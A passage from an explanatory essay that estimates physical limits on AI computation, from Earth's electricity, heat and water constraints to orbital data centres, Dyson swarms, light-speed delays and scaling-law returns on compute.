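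Chip supply is another constraint. The IEA expects the shortage of high-bandwidth memory to last at least until the end of 2027, and also lists advanced chip packaging and power equipment as bottlenecks. Electricity may be the easier problem to solve with money. Ostrovsky argues that companies able to pay for AI chips can probably pay for the power to run them, since power costs much less. He also cites an estimate that the American grid could free up 76 gigawatts if data centres cut their annual energy use by 0.25% by partly shutting down at times of peak demand. However, owners who have spent billions on chips want to run them all the time.

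Cooling gets harder as racks draw more power. The power density of AI servers rose 11-fold between 2020 and 2025, and the IEA expects another fourfold rise by 2027. A rack the size of a large refrigerator could then draw as much power as 65 households at peak, all of which has to leave the rack as heat. In a modern centre, liquid circulates through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to a separate stream of water, which carries it to equipment outdoors.

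Many sites get rid of heat outdoors by evaporating water. Evaporating a litre absorbs about 2.4 million joules, so a one-gigawatt site that lost all its heat this way would use about 420 litres a second, or 36,000 cubic metres a day. That can be too much for a dry region. Sites can instead blow air over radiators, which uses almost no water but needs more equipment and electricity for fans. This works best with hot coolant, and the 45 °C coolant that NVIDIA's Rubin racks accept is hotter than the outdoor air almost everywhere. A shortage of water can therefore rule out a site or raise its costs, but it doesn't limit how much computing the world can build.

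Memory shortages can end and governments can build more transmission lines, so a long-run ceiling has to come from the total energy available and the heat produced by using it.

### Forethought's five orders of magnitude

Forethought estimated that energy on Earth would allow chip production to grow by about five orders of magnitude. AI's share of electricity could rise about 100-fold, from 0.1–0.3% to 10–30%, and solar power could increase the energy the economy captures about 3,000-fold. Multiplied together, these give growth of about 300,000-fold.

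The first factor is now too large. AI-focused centres used 0.49% of the world's electricity in 2025, so reaching 10–30% would be a 20- to 60-fold increase. The IEA's total for world consumption is lower, at 28,200 TWh in 2025 and 33,600 TWh in 2030, according to Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*. If AI centres use 465 TWh in 2030, their share will be 1.4%, leaving only a 7- to 22-fold increase. Some of the change since Forethought's estimate comes from better data. Forethought assumed that AI accounted for 10–20% of data-centre electricity, whereas the IEA's figures imply about a third. The ceiling is still 10–30%, but growth in AI's electricity use has reduced the increase that remains possible.

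The second factor is a bigger problem, because the economy would have to capture about half of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. In 2024, the world used 177,000 TWh of primary energy, which counts fuels before power stations convert them. This is an average of about 2 × 10¹³ watts, somewhat more than the 2021 figure that Ho and colleagues used. Multiplying it by 3,000 gives 6 × 10¹⁶ watts, and the Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight.

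Solar panels could not deliver that much. Averaged over day, night and weather, about 185 watts of sunlight reach each square metre of Earth's surface. A panel that converts 20% of it produces 37 watts per square metre. Covering the entire planet with such panels, oceans included, would yield 1.9 × 10¹⁶ watts, less than a third of the amount required.

The factor makes more sense if it multiplies electricity alone, which was about 3.6 × 10¹² watts in 2025. The result is then 1.1 × 10¹⁶ watts, which would still need solar panels on 58% of the Earth's surface, about twice the area of all its land. Panels on a tenth of the land, an area nearly the size of Russia, would produce 5.5 × 10¹⁴ watts.

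The table gives AI 10–30% of each supply and compares the result with the 18 gigawatts that AI-focused centres averaged in 2025.

| Energy supply | Total (watts) | Growth in AI's power | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| World electricity in 2025 | 3.6 × 10¹² | 20–60 times | 1.3–1.8 |
| Panels on a tenth of the land | 5.5 × 10¹⁴ | 3,100–9,300 times | 3.5–4.0 |
| 3,000 times world electricity | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 61,000–185,000 times | 4.8–5.3 |
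| 3,000 times world primary energy | 6 × 10¹⁶ | 340,000–1 million times | 5.5–6.0 |

Forethought's figure of five orders of magnitude matches the third row. The second row is closer to something people might conceivably build, and it is a little over one order of magnitude lower. Panels twice as efficient would recover 0.3 orders of magnitude. The difference between the rows is small compared with the uncertainty in the number of bits erased per FLOP, which spans almost four orders of magnitude. Even the second row allows for thousands of times more power than AI uses today.

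### Heat over the whole planet

Almost all the electricity a data centre uses turns into heat, and cooling equipment only moves that heat into the air or water outside. The planet can lose heat only by radiating it into space, and it has to warm up to radiate more.

The Earth's surface is 5.1 × 10¹⁴ square metres, so an extra watt for every square metre is 5.1 × 10¹⁴ watts, about 25 times the world's present energy use. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds roughly 4 watts per square metre of heating and would eventually warm the planet by about 3 °C, so one extra watt per square metre would eventually warm it by about 0.8 °C. Going further is physically possible, but one watt per square metre is a convenient mark for the point at which the heat from computing would become a climate problem in its own right.

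At 300 kelvin and Landauer's limit, 5.1 × 10¹⁴ watts can erase 1.8 × 10³⁵ bits per second. If an 8-bit FLOP erases 320 bits, the ceiling is 5.6 × 10³² FLOP/s. With present hardware, about 540,000 data centres with 946 megawatts of IT power each, the size of Colossus 2 in the summer of 2026, would produce the same heat. Allowing 40% for cooling and other overheads lowers the number to 385,000, which together would do about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP/s at peak speed. Ostrovsky puts the training of a recent leading model at around 10²⁶ FLOP, so these centres could do the arithmetic for about nine such runs every second.

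This calculation counts only the heat released at the data centres, but generating the electricity can release heat too. A fission plant turns about a third of its heat into electricity, so delivering one joule to a data centre releases about three joules of heat, two at the plant and one at the chips. A fusion plant that drove a steam turbine would do only slightly better.

Sunlight is different because the ground would have absorbed most of it anyway and turned it into heat. A panel diverts part of that energy to a data centre, where it becomes heat a little later and somewhere else. The planet gains heat only to the extent that the panel is darker than the surface it covers:

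extra heat per joule of electricity = (share of sunlight the ground reflects − share the panel reflects) ÷ panel efficiency

The table assumes a panel that reflects 10% of sunlight and converts 20%.

| Power source | Heat added per joule of electricity | Electricity for 1 watt per square metre (watts) |
|---|---|---|
| Fission, one-third efficient | 3 joules | 1.7 × 10¹⁴ |
| Fusion, 40% efficient | 2.5 joules | 2.0 × 10¹⁴ |
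| Panels on bright desert (reflects 40%) | 1.5 joules | 3.4 × 10¹⁴ |
| Panels on grassland (reflects 20%) | 0.5 joule | 1.0 × 10¹⁵ |
| Panels on open sea (reflects 6%) | −0.2 joule | no limit from heat |

Solar power adds less heat than fission or fusion in every row, but only by a factor of two in a bright desert. At sea, the panels reflect more sunlight than the water did and cool the planet slightly. These rough figures ignore clouds and changes in the wind, but they show that solar power on land also has a heat limit eventually. On grassland, the heating would reach one watt per square metre when panels covered an area equal to about 18% of the world's land.

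Forethought's largest figure, 6 × 10¹⁶ watts, could not come from fission or fusion. Even if the plants wasted nothing, the heat would be about 119 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, about half of what the Earth now absorbs from the Sun. The planet would have to warm by about 27 °C to radiate this heat away, before counting feedbacks such as melting ice.

Gas plants also release heat directly, but the carbon dioxide they emit traps far more heat over the following decades. At the power levels AI uses now and will probably use in the near future, emissions are a larger climate concern than direct heat. The IEA expects data-centre emissions to double to around 350 million tonnes a year by 2035, about 2% of the electricity sector's total.

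### A planetary limit within a few years?

Two papers from 2026 argue that heat will constrain AI much sooner. In *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) claim that if computation keeps growing exponentially, the main bottleneck for AI in the coming decades will be thermodynamics and the Earth's finite heat capacity, rather than data or money. They also note that solar and wind power only redirect energy that already reaches the Earth, while fossil fuels and fission add new heat. This is broadly right, although they overlook that dark solar panels can absorb sunlight the ground would have reflected.

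Their conclusion depends on a growth rate and on a maximum for the planet's heat, but they give no number for either. The next table uses one watt per square metre as the maximum and starts from AI's 18 gigawatts in 2025. It includes only the heat released at the data centres.

| Growth in AI's power use | Based on | Years to reach 1 watt per square metre |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3-fold a year | Record power of a single site | 12 |
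| Doubling every year | Ostrovsky's trend for leading data centres | 15 |
| 50% a year | AI-focused centres in 2025 | 25 |
| Tripling every five years | The IEA's projection to 2030 | 47 |

The date when heat would limit growth ranges from the late 2030s to the 2070s, depending on which recent figure one extrapolates. The fastest rows in the table are implausible. If AI's power use doubled every year, it would match the world's current electricity generation in under eight years and its current total energy use in just over ten. Limits on power plants, grids and chips would slow growth long before heat did.

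Zhu and Zhu's assumption is also about computation, and heat grows more slowly than computation as chips become more efficient. If the FLOPs per joule of AI hardware kept rising by 40% a year, computation could grow by 40% a year without producing more heat. Heat would grow in proportion to computation only when efficiency stopped improving, for example at the ceiling for conventional chips.

Their second paper contains the more alarming claim. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II*, give humanity 6.5 years before it breaches a critical threshold. They start from the 0.3 °C that they say remains before global warming reaches 1.5 °C. They multiply this by an estimate of the climate's heat capacity, and then divide by the heat the Earth is now gaining each year:

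0.3 °C × 4.76 × 10²³ joules per °C ÷ (2.19 × 10²² joules per year) ≈ 6.5 years

The yearly gain corresponds to 1.36 watts per square metre, the amount by which the sunlight the Earth absorbs exceeds the heat it radiates. The calculation holds this figure constant and includes no term for AI. Zhu and Zhu call it the path without AI's involvement. The countdown is therefore a forecast of greenhouse warming, accurate or not, and cannot be evidence that AI is approaching a physical limit.

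It is also a rough forecast. It implies warming of about 0.46 °C a decade, well above the recent rate of around a quarter of a degree. Governments agreed on the 1.5 °C target because the risks grow as the planet warms. Climate scientists do not generally expect the sudden, irreversible collapse of the global ecosystem that Zhu and Zhu predict at that point.

AI's direct heat barely changes the result. The 155 TWh that AI-focused data centres used in 2025 is 5.6 × 10¹⁷ joules, about one part in 39,000 of the yearly gain. Without that heat, the 6.5 years would be about an hour and a half longer. If AI's power use doubled every year throughout, its heat would shorten the 6.5 years by a day or two.

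Zhu and Zhu acknowledge that AI's heat is currently a minor factor, but they also describe a runaway case in which AI growth cuts the time to four or five years. For waste heat alone to do this, AI would have to release an average of 10 to 22 times the world's present energy use over those years, starting now. Even if AI's power use grew tenfold every year, it would still take about five years, and by the end AI would be using more than 100 times as much energy as the world does today.

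## Adding sunlight and space beyond Earth

A computer in space runs on sunlight that would mostly have missed the Earth and releases its heat outside the atmosphere, so the planet's heat limit doesn't apply to it. It still has to get rid of that heat, and because a vacuum has no air or water to carry heat away, it can do so only by radiation, mostly as infrared light.

### Radiators

A black surface at temperature T radiates σT⁴ of heat per square metre, where σ is a constant of nature, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watt per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. At 300 kelvin this is 459 watts per square metre. A flat panel radiates from both faces, so a one-gigawatt data centre needs

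10⁹ watts ÷ (2 × 459 watts per square metre) ≈ 1.1 million square metres

or about 1.1 square kilometres of panel. Absorbed sunlight adds to this. Near the Earth, sunlight delivers 1,361 watts per square metre. A panel with one white face turned to the Sun, absorbing a fifth of the light, would take in about 270 watts per square metre, and the area needed would rise to about 1.5 square kilometres. Designers therefore turn radiators edge-on to the Sun, although in low orbit the Earth's own infrared glow still warms them.

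The solar panels need more room than the radiators. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google's plan for computing in orbit, assumes that present satellites use cells that convert 22% of sunlight and fill 90% of the panel. Generating a gigawatt would then take about 3.7 square kilometres of panels.

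A hotter radiator sheds far more heat, but each erased bit also releases more. Radiated heat rises as T⁴ and Landauer's minimum rises as T, so the number of erasures that one square metre can support rises as T³:

erasures per second per square metre = σT⁴ ÷ (kT ln 2) = σT³ ÷ (k ln 2)

| Temperature (kelvin) | Heat radiated per face (watts per square metre) | Least heat per erasure (joules) | Most erasures per second per square metre of face | Panel for 1 gigawatt (square kilometres) |
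|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 29 | 1.4 × 10⁻²¹ | 2.0 × 10²² | 17 |
| 300 | 459 | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ | 1.6 × 10²³ | 1.1 |
| 400 | 1,450 | 3.8 × 10⁻²¹ | 3.8 × 10²³ | 0.34 |
| 600 | 7,350 | 5.7 × 10⁻²¹ | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 0.07 |

On Earth, cooling a computer below the temperature of its surroundings saves no energy overall, because the refrigerator uses up what the computer saves. Deep space is at 2.7 kelvin, so a large enough radiator can cool a computer there without a refrigerator. At Landauer's limit, lowering the computer's temperature from 300 to 150 kelvin doubles the number of bits a gigawatt can erase per second but requires 16 times the radiator area. A machine at the limit should therefore run hot if it is short of radiator area and cold if it is short of energy.

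Present chips release hundreds of thousands of times Landauer's minimum heat, assuming 320 erasures per FLOP, and their heat per FLOP hardly depends on temperature. Hotter radiators therefore allow more computing per square metre of radiator, up to the temperature at which the chips fail.

### Google's test satellite

Satellites already run small AI models for jobs such as spotting clouds. Google's Project Suncatcher aims to build whole data centres from satellites that carry its AI chips, called TPUs. The satellites would orbit along the line between day and night, where they would be in sunlight almost all the time. A solar panel there can collect up to eight times as much energy a year as one at mid-latitudes on the ground.

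Agüera y Arcas and colleagues describe an example cluster of 81 satellites within a radius of one kilometre. Tightly coupled AI chips need links of about 10 terabits per second, but commercial links between satellites carry 1 to 100 gigabits per second. The satellites fly close together because laser beams spread out, so the received power falls with the square of the distance. Standard high-capacity equipment therefore works only within a few hundred kilometres, and much shorter distances leave room for several beams side by side.

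Before any launch, the team simulated the orbits, sent 800 gigabits per second each way across a laboratory bench, and put a TPU in a proton beam. The chip's memory began to behave irregularly after 2,000 rad (a unit of radiation dose), nearly three times the dose expected over five years in orbit. Radiation also corrupted calculations without warning about once per 17 rad, which would mean around nine such errors per chip per year in orbit. A chip answering one request a second would give a wrong answer about once in three million requests. But a training run on 100,000 chips would suffer an error every 36 seconds, and according to the paper, the effect on training needs further study.

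The first Project Suncatcher satellite launched on 1 October 2026 with four TPUs and about one kilowatt of solar power. According to WXXI News' *Google launches Project Suncatcher, a step towards AI data centers in space* (2026), heat limits the chips to running for 15 minutes at a time. The Vanguard USA's *Google's Suncatcher satellite runs Gemma 4 on a TPU in orbit* (2026) gives a limit of about 20 minutes, with one chip running at a time, and attributes it to the chip's power demand. On 30 October, Beals's *We've received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite* (2026) announced the first AI response from a data-centre TPU in orbit, which was a haiku.

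The flight showed that a data-centre chip could survive launch and work in orbit a few weeks later, as an NVIDIA H100 on a satellite from the startup Starcloud had done the year before. It did not show that large-scale AI data centres in space are viable, though Information Age's *Pings in space* takes it as confirmation. Google has not yet tested laser links between satellites in orbit, which it plans to do with a pair of satellites in 2027, and it still lists cooling as an open research problem. Information Age reports that the chips can give off over 100,000 watts per square metre while the radiators shed about 300. At those rates, each square metre of chip needs more than 300 square metres of radiator, plus a system to carry the heat between them.

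Brandon Lucia, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, told WXXI News that he thinks much of the technology has worked at a research level. His main objections are heat and repairs. A technician can replace a broken chip on Earth, but Lucia expects the cost and complexity of such work to be 10 or perhaps 100 times higher in orbit. Google's simplest solution for broken chips is to launch spares.

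Launch prices matter as much. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues calculate that at $200 per kilogram, launches would cost about $810 a year per kilowatt if AI satellites weighed as little per kilowatt as SpaceX's Starlink satellites. American data centres pay $570 to $3,000 a year per kilowatt for electricity. At about 20 kilograms per kilowatt, a gigawatt of satellites would weigh 20,500 tonnes and cost $4.1 billion to launch. At present prices, which Free Press Journal's *AI Data Centres In Space?* puts at $1,500 to $2,900 per kilogram, launching them would cost $31 billion to $60 billion, and they might last five years.

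The comparison with electricity bills makes space look cheaper than it would be, because it leaves out the cost of building the satellites and because a Starlink satellite doesn't have to cool racks of AI chips. Google expects launch costs to fall to $200 per kilogram by about 2035 only if SpaceX's new Starship rocket flies around 180 times a year. Travis Beals, who leads the project, doesn't expect computing to be cheaper in space than on Earth within five years.

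### SpaceX's million satellites

SpaceX has sought permission for a much larger project, though it has demonstrated much less. In January 2026 it applied to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses satellites in the United States, to launch up to a million data-centre satellites. SpaceX called the project the "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization" (FCC, 2026), meaning one that can use all of its star's power. The FCC approved the plan, now called Starmind, on 25 November.

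New Atlas' *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* reports that each satellite would have up to 250 kilowatts of peak solar power and 110 square metres of two-sided radiator. Even a perfectly black radiator of that size would shed only about 100 kilowatts at 300 kelvin (27 °C) and about 128 at 45 °C, the temperature of the coolant that enters NVIDIA's Rubin racks. To shed all 250, it would have to run at about 103 °C. The satellites may not need to run that hot, since 250 kilowatts is a peak and some of them would spend part of each orbit in the Earth's shadow. But the satellites as described couldn't run ordinary chips at full power all the time.

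Starmind's million satellites at peak would supply 250 gigawatts, about 14 times what AI-focused data centres used on average in 2025. Panels on a tenth of the Earth's land could supply about 2,000 times as much. Starmind is attractive because it avoids grid queues and local opposition, but it would not raise the energy ceiling beyond what the Earth allows.

*Green light for Starmind* (Wall, 2026) reports that SpaceX aims to launch the first of these satellites in the third quarter of 2027. SpaceX had given 2028 in an earlier filing for investors, and the licence requires one to be operating by November 2033. Humanity has launched about 28,000 satellites since 1957. If Starmind's satellites lasted five years, as SpaceX expects of its next Starlink satellites, keeping a million in orbit would mean launching 200,000 a year.

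Amazon's satellite business and the satellite operator Viasat, which both compete with SpaceX, asked the FCC to refuse SpaceX's application for one million data center satellites, as did the American Astronomical Society. Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026) lists the concerns as collisions, satellites that fail before their operators can dispose of them, and debris that could hurt people on the ground. SpaceX promised to check each satellite at a low altitude before raising it. In Broadband Breakfast's *SpaceX Seeks FCC Approval For One Million Satellites in Space* (2026), the physicist Peter Plavchan objects that one company could fill every useful orbit and keep everyone else out.

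### All the light of the Sun

The Sun emits about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. A swarm of solar collectors that surrounded it could in principle capture nearly all of this, an idea that bears the name of the physicist Freeman Dyson. At 300 kelvin the swarm could erase at most

3.8 × 10²⁶ watts ÷ (2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joule per bit) ≈ 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ bits per second

At 320 erasures per 8-bit FLOP, the ceiling is about 4 × 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s. Even at Colossus 2's current efficiency, the Sun's output would power about 6 × 10³⁸ FLOP/s, 17 orders of magnitude more than that site's peak.

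Forethought estimates that capturing all the Sun's energy would add nine orders of magnitude to the five available on Earth, for a total of 14. Nine orders of magnitude is roughly the ratio of the Sun's output to the sunlight that strikes the Earth, which is 2.2 billion to one. But panels on Earth could turn only a small part of that sunlight into electricity, so the step from the Earth to the Sun is larger than Forethought estimates. If AI used 10–30% of the Sun's output, its power would grow by 15.3 to 15.8 orders of magnitude from the 18 gigawatts of 2025.

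A closed shell around the Sun would still have to shed its heat, and it could do so only from its outer surface, because heat radiated inwards would land on the other side of the shell. At the Earth's distance from the Sun, it would settle at about 393 kelvin, or 120 °C. To run at 300 kelvin, it would need a radius 1.7 times as large. At one kilogram per square metre, that larger shell would weigh about 8 × 10²³ kilograms, more than Mars.

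A shell's temperature is inversely proportional to the square root of its radius, so the number of bits it can erase rises with the square root of the radius. A shell 100 times as far from the Sun as the Earth would run at 39 kelvin and could erase ten times as many bits as one at the Earth's distance, but it would need 10,000 times as much material.

### Signal delay

Such a swarm could not work as a single computer, although adding up its FLOP/s treats it as one. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so the parts of a large machine have to wait for data from each other. The table gives the time light takes to cross each distance in a vacuum, the number of 8-bit FLOPs one H100 could do in that time, and the total wait if a training run had to synchronize all its parts 100,000 times.

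| Distance | Light takes | FLOPs by one H100 meanwhile | Wait over 100,000 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across a data centre (1 kilometre) | 3.3 microseconds | 6.6 × 10⁹ | 0.3 second |
| Across Google's example cluster (2 kilometres) | 6.7 microseconds | 1.3 × 10¹⁰ | 0.7 second |
| Halfway round the Earth (20,000 kilometres) | 67 milliseconds | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ | 1.9 hours |
| Across the Earth's orbit (300 million kilometres) | 16.6 minutes | 2.0 × 10¹⁸ | 3.2 years |

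Light takes about 50% longer to travel through glass fibre than through a vacuum. Within a data centre, signal delay adds almost nothing to a training run that lasts months. Across the Earth, the delay is still tolerable, and the capacity of the links matters more. If the hardware were spread across the Earth's orbit, waiting for signals would alone take more than three years. Signal delay is also a problem for Lloyd's one-litre laptop, since each of its bits flips billions of times while light crosses the box.

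A machine as wide as the Earth's orbit would therefore work as many separate computers that occasionally exchange results. That is a minor limitation if the work divides easily, such as when millions of copies of a trained model answer different questions. Training a single model across the whole machine would require methods that let the machine's parts work independently for long periods.

Designers of orbital computing systems already face this choice on a smaller scale. *Space AI Infrastructure* (2026) separates free-flying satellites, which serve nearby users, from tight formations that act as one data centre. The Vanguard USA cites TechCrunch's view that SpaceX's satellites would be too far apart to share processing effectively. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) avoids long links by placing chips half a metre apart on one long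 satellite and connecting them with copper.

In Google's layout, the number of satellites rises with the square of the cluster's radius, so a cluster must widen to supply more power. If each satellite supplied 28 kilowatts, the paper's estimate for a Starlink satellite, 81 satellites would supply 2.3 megawatts. A gigawatt would take about 36,000 satellites in a cluster 42 kilometres across.

### Expanding at the speed of light

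The speed of light also limits how fast a system can acquire resources beyond the Sun. Suppose that it sends machines in every direction at nearly the speed of light, c, and that they start using whatever they find the moment they arrive. After a time t they have reached everything inside a sphere of radius ct. If space is flat and isn't expanding, and matter has an average density ρ, the mass within reach is

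M ≤ (4π/3) ρ c³ t³

Doubling the time gives at most eight times the mass. The growth rate is 3/t, which is 30% a year after ten years, 3% after a hundred and 0.3% after a thousand. Exponential growth keeps the same percentage rate forever, so it must eventually exceed growth with the cube of time.

Exponential growth in AI's power use would conflict with the speed-of-light limit soon after it reached the Sun's entire output. If power use doubled every year from 18 gigawatts, it would equal the Sun's output after about 54 years. A year later it would need the output of a second Sun, but the nearest other stars are more than four light-years away. At the IEA's slower rate, a tripling every five years, power use would take about 170 years to reach the Sun's output and only three more years to need a second Sun.

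The cubic bound is higher than machines could reach in practice. Machines travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would reach a thousandth of the volume in the same time. The Milky Way is a disc roughly 1,000 light-years thick, so once the sphere is wider than the disc is thick, the number of stars inside it grows only with the square of time. If the results have to return to the starting point by time t, only resources within ct/2 can contribute, which is an eighth of the volume.

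### Computing for ever on finite energy

Even if the growth rate is capped, the total amount of computation may be unlimited. Dyson argued in 1979 that even a civilisation with a fixed store of energy could compute without limit. His scheme relies on the universe cooling as it expands, because the minimum heat released per erased bit falls with temperature.

Suppose a civilisation has one joule stored. It spends half a joule at 3 kelvin, enough for about 1.7 × 10²² erasures. It then shuts down until the universe has cooled to 1.5 kelvin, when a quarter of a joule is enough for the same number. Each period of activity uses half of the remaining energy at half the previous temperature, so every period allows as much thinking as the last. The periods can continue forever without using more than one joule in total. The pauses between them keep getting longer, partly because a cold machine radiates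 its waste heat very slowly.

Dyson assumed that the temperature could fall towards zero. In the late 1990s astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. If it continues to do so, nothing beyond a certain distance, called the horizon, can ever reach us. Theory predicts that the horizon gives off faint radiation, with a temperature of about 2.8 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin at the present expansion rate. No computer can get colder than that without spending energy on refrigeration, so each erasure takes at least a fixed amount of energy, and a finite store of energy allows only a finite number of erasures.

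*Universal Limits on Computation* (Krauss and Starkman, 2004) calculates the most energy that anyone could ever collect in an expanding universe. It imagines a shell of self-copying machines that spreads out at the speed of light, turns all the matter it meets into radiation and beams the energy home. The expansion of space weakens the beams on the way, and energy from beyond half the horizon distance, about 7 billion light-years, never arrives. The most that anyone could collect is about 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules, a sixty-fourth of the energy of matter within the horizon. Dividing this by the minimum heat per bit gives a limit of 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits for all of the future. Lloyd's estimate of all the computation in the visible universe so far is about the same, which may be a coincidence.

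They also considered computing where the energy is instead of moving it. Each distant computer has to finish and send back its results before it passes out of reach. By their formula, a computer at a tenth of the horizon distance has about 31 billion years, and one at four tenths has under 6 billion. Together, the distant computers could do about a sixth as much computation as a central computer.

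Most of the 10¹²⁰ comes from waiting for the universe to cool before using the energy. The same energy used at 300 kelvin would erase only about 10⁸⁸ bits. The background radiation left over from the big bang would take about a trillion years to cool to the horizon's temperature.

Krauss and Starkman concluded that Moore's law cannot last more than 600 years, which matches about 400 doublings of 18 months each, starting from a single bit. Starting from what AI data centres now process in a year, at 320 bit erasures per FLOP, there is room for about 290 doublings, or 440 years. The speed of light would probably end the doubling long before either limit.

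Dyson's side had two replies. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) reports that he defended his core argument by replacing digital computers with analogue ones, but it also cites him as saying that the scheme fails if the acceleration continues. The other reply is reversible computing, which has no minimum heat per operation. Krauss and Starkman accepted that it was possible in theory but doubted that it would help, because a machine still has to erase something. Correcting errors alone would require erasure. At one error in 10¹⁵ operations, it would use up the 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ erasures after about 3 × 10¹³³ operations.

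## Working out what more computation buys in capability

Physics limits how many operations a machine can do, but it does not limit how much those operations achieve. An argument that physics caps intelligence therefore also needs a rule for how much ability a given number of operations can produce.

Even in simple computing, the gain from more computation depends on the task. With ten times as many operations, a computer can scan a list ten times as long, but it can multiply two square tables of numbers only about 2.2 times as wide, because the work grows with the cube of the width. If it is trying every possible PIN, it can handle just one more digit. Nobody knows how intelligence grows with computation. Researchers have instead measured the effects of particular uses of computation, such as training a larger model, letting a model reason for longer and running more copies of it.

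### Larger training runs

The best measurements concern training. Language models learn by predicting the next token in a text, and their loss measures how badly they do it. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of one bit per token. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes and fitted a formula to the results:

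loss = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The formula gives the loss in nats (one nat is 1.44 bits). Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, so a developer with ten times the computation can increase both N and D by a factor of 3.2. The table starts from a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens.

| Training computation (FLOP) | Loss (bits per token) | Saving from the last tenfold increase | Typical probability given to the correct token |
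|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10²³ | 2.79 | – | 14.4% |
| 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 2.69 | 0.10 | 15.5% |
| 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 2.62 | 0.07 | 16.3% |
| 5.9 × 10²⁶ | 2.56 | 0.05 | 16.9% |

Each tenfold increase in computation reduces the loss by an amount about 30% smaller than the previous reduction, and takes ten times as much additional computation. With unlimited computation the loss would level off at 2.44 bits. The lower rows extrapolate beyond the models that Hoffmann's team trained, and a 2024 refit of the same data gave about 1.82 for the first constant.

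Takahashi and Hayashi express the same pattern in energy. If the gap between the loss and its floor shrinks in proportion to computation to the power −α, the improvement from one more joule falls in proportion to computation to the power −(1 + α). For the formula above, α is about 0.15, so after a tenfold increase in computation, each extra joule lowers the loss by about a fourteenth as much as before. They attribute today's diminishing returns to algorithms and engineering inefficiencies, such as idle hardware, data movement and cooling, rather than to thermodynamics.

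Loss is also a poor guide to ability. A small saving of 0.1 bit per token adds up to about 100 bits over a 1,000-token passage, so the larger model gives the real passage a probability about 10³⁰ times higher than the smaller model does. A developer cannot tell from the per-token saving or the probability ratio whether the larger model can fix a bug that the smaller one could not.

Leading companies now rarely publish the computation behind their models, so outsiders cannot fit the same curve to the models of 2026. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, is one of the clearer recent examples of what a larger model gains. OpenAI described it as the company's largest model yet. It correctly answered 71% of the questions on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, compared with 54% for the earlier GPT-4o. But o3-mini, a much cheaper model that OpenAI had trained to reason at length, correctly answered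 80%.

### Longer reasoning

A reasoning model writes out many steps before it answers, so its operator can spend more computation on each question. The operator can also have the model try the same question many times. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success and somebody can recognise a correct answer, at least one of ten attempts will succeed 65% of the time, and at least one of 100 almost always will. If the chance is 0.1%, ten attempts produce a success only 1% of the time. Extra attempts add nothing if the model has no chance of success, and they help much less if nobody can check the answers.

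In December 2024, the ARC Prize Foundation tested an early version of OpenAI's o3 model on a set of visual puzzles. With six attempts per puzzle, it solved 75.7%. With 1,024 attempts, which took about 172 times as much computation, it solved 87.5%, cutting its failures nearly in half.

Longer reasoning can even make models less accurate. In July 2025, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere described tasks where this happened, including simple counting questions padded with irrelevant details.

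### More copies and faster copies

Running more copies of a model helps if the work divides. Suppose that a tenth of a project consists of steps that have to happen one after another. Ten copies then finish it 5.3 times as fast as one, 100 copies finish it 9.2 times as fast, and no number of copies makes it more than ten times as fast. The formula, which engineers call Amdahl's law, is

speed-up = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s)/n)

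where s is the share of the work that cannot be divided and n is the number of copies.

In a system Anthropic described in June 2025, one copy of its Claude model directed several others in researching a question. The group outperformed a single copy by 90% on Anthropic's own test, but it used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while a single copy used four times as many. Anthropic added that most programming work has fewer tasks that copies can do at the same time than research does.

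Faster copies suit work that has to happen in order. A copy that runs ten times as fast gives the same answers but does 100 days of thinking in ten. It may still have to wait for an experiment or a delivery. If such waiting takes up a tenth of the slower copy's time on a project, then by the same formula the faster copy finishes the project 5.3 times as fast.

Hardware often makes it easier to run many copies of an AI model than to run fast ones. Cannell's online essay *Brain Efficiency* (2022) estimated that one 2021 graphics chip could do the arithmetic for a network the size of a human brain at the brain's speed, but had less than a thousandth of the memory needed. Holding one network would therefore take about 1,000 chips, which could then run about 1,000 copies at once. Reversible chips would also favor many copies over fast ones, since they save energy by running slowly.

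### Learning and control per joule

In a February 2026 paper, Takahashi and Hayashi tried to link energy to intelligence more directly by proposing two measures in bits per joule, one for learning about the world and one for acting on it.

They call the measure for learning thermodynamic epiplexity per joule. It counts the new bits of information about the hidden structure of an environment that a system stores, and divides them by the energy the system uses:

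learning efficiency = I(W after; Z | W before) ÷ energy

Z is the hidden structure, W is the system's internal state, and I is the information one gives about the other. Suppose a robot enters a maze that could have any of 1,024 equally likely layouts. If it uses five joules to work out the layout, it has learned 10 bits at an efficiency of two bits per joule. A robot that already knew the layout would score zero, because the measure counts only new information.

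The measure for control is empowerment per joule. Empowerment is the largest amount of information that a system's actions can carry about what it later observes. A robot arm that can reliably put a block in any one of eight places has an empowerment of three bits. If each placement takes six joules, that is half a bit per joule. Empowerment doesn't account for how useful the options are, so an arm that could reach 1,000 useless positions would score higher than one that could reach eight useful ones.

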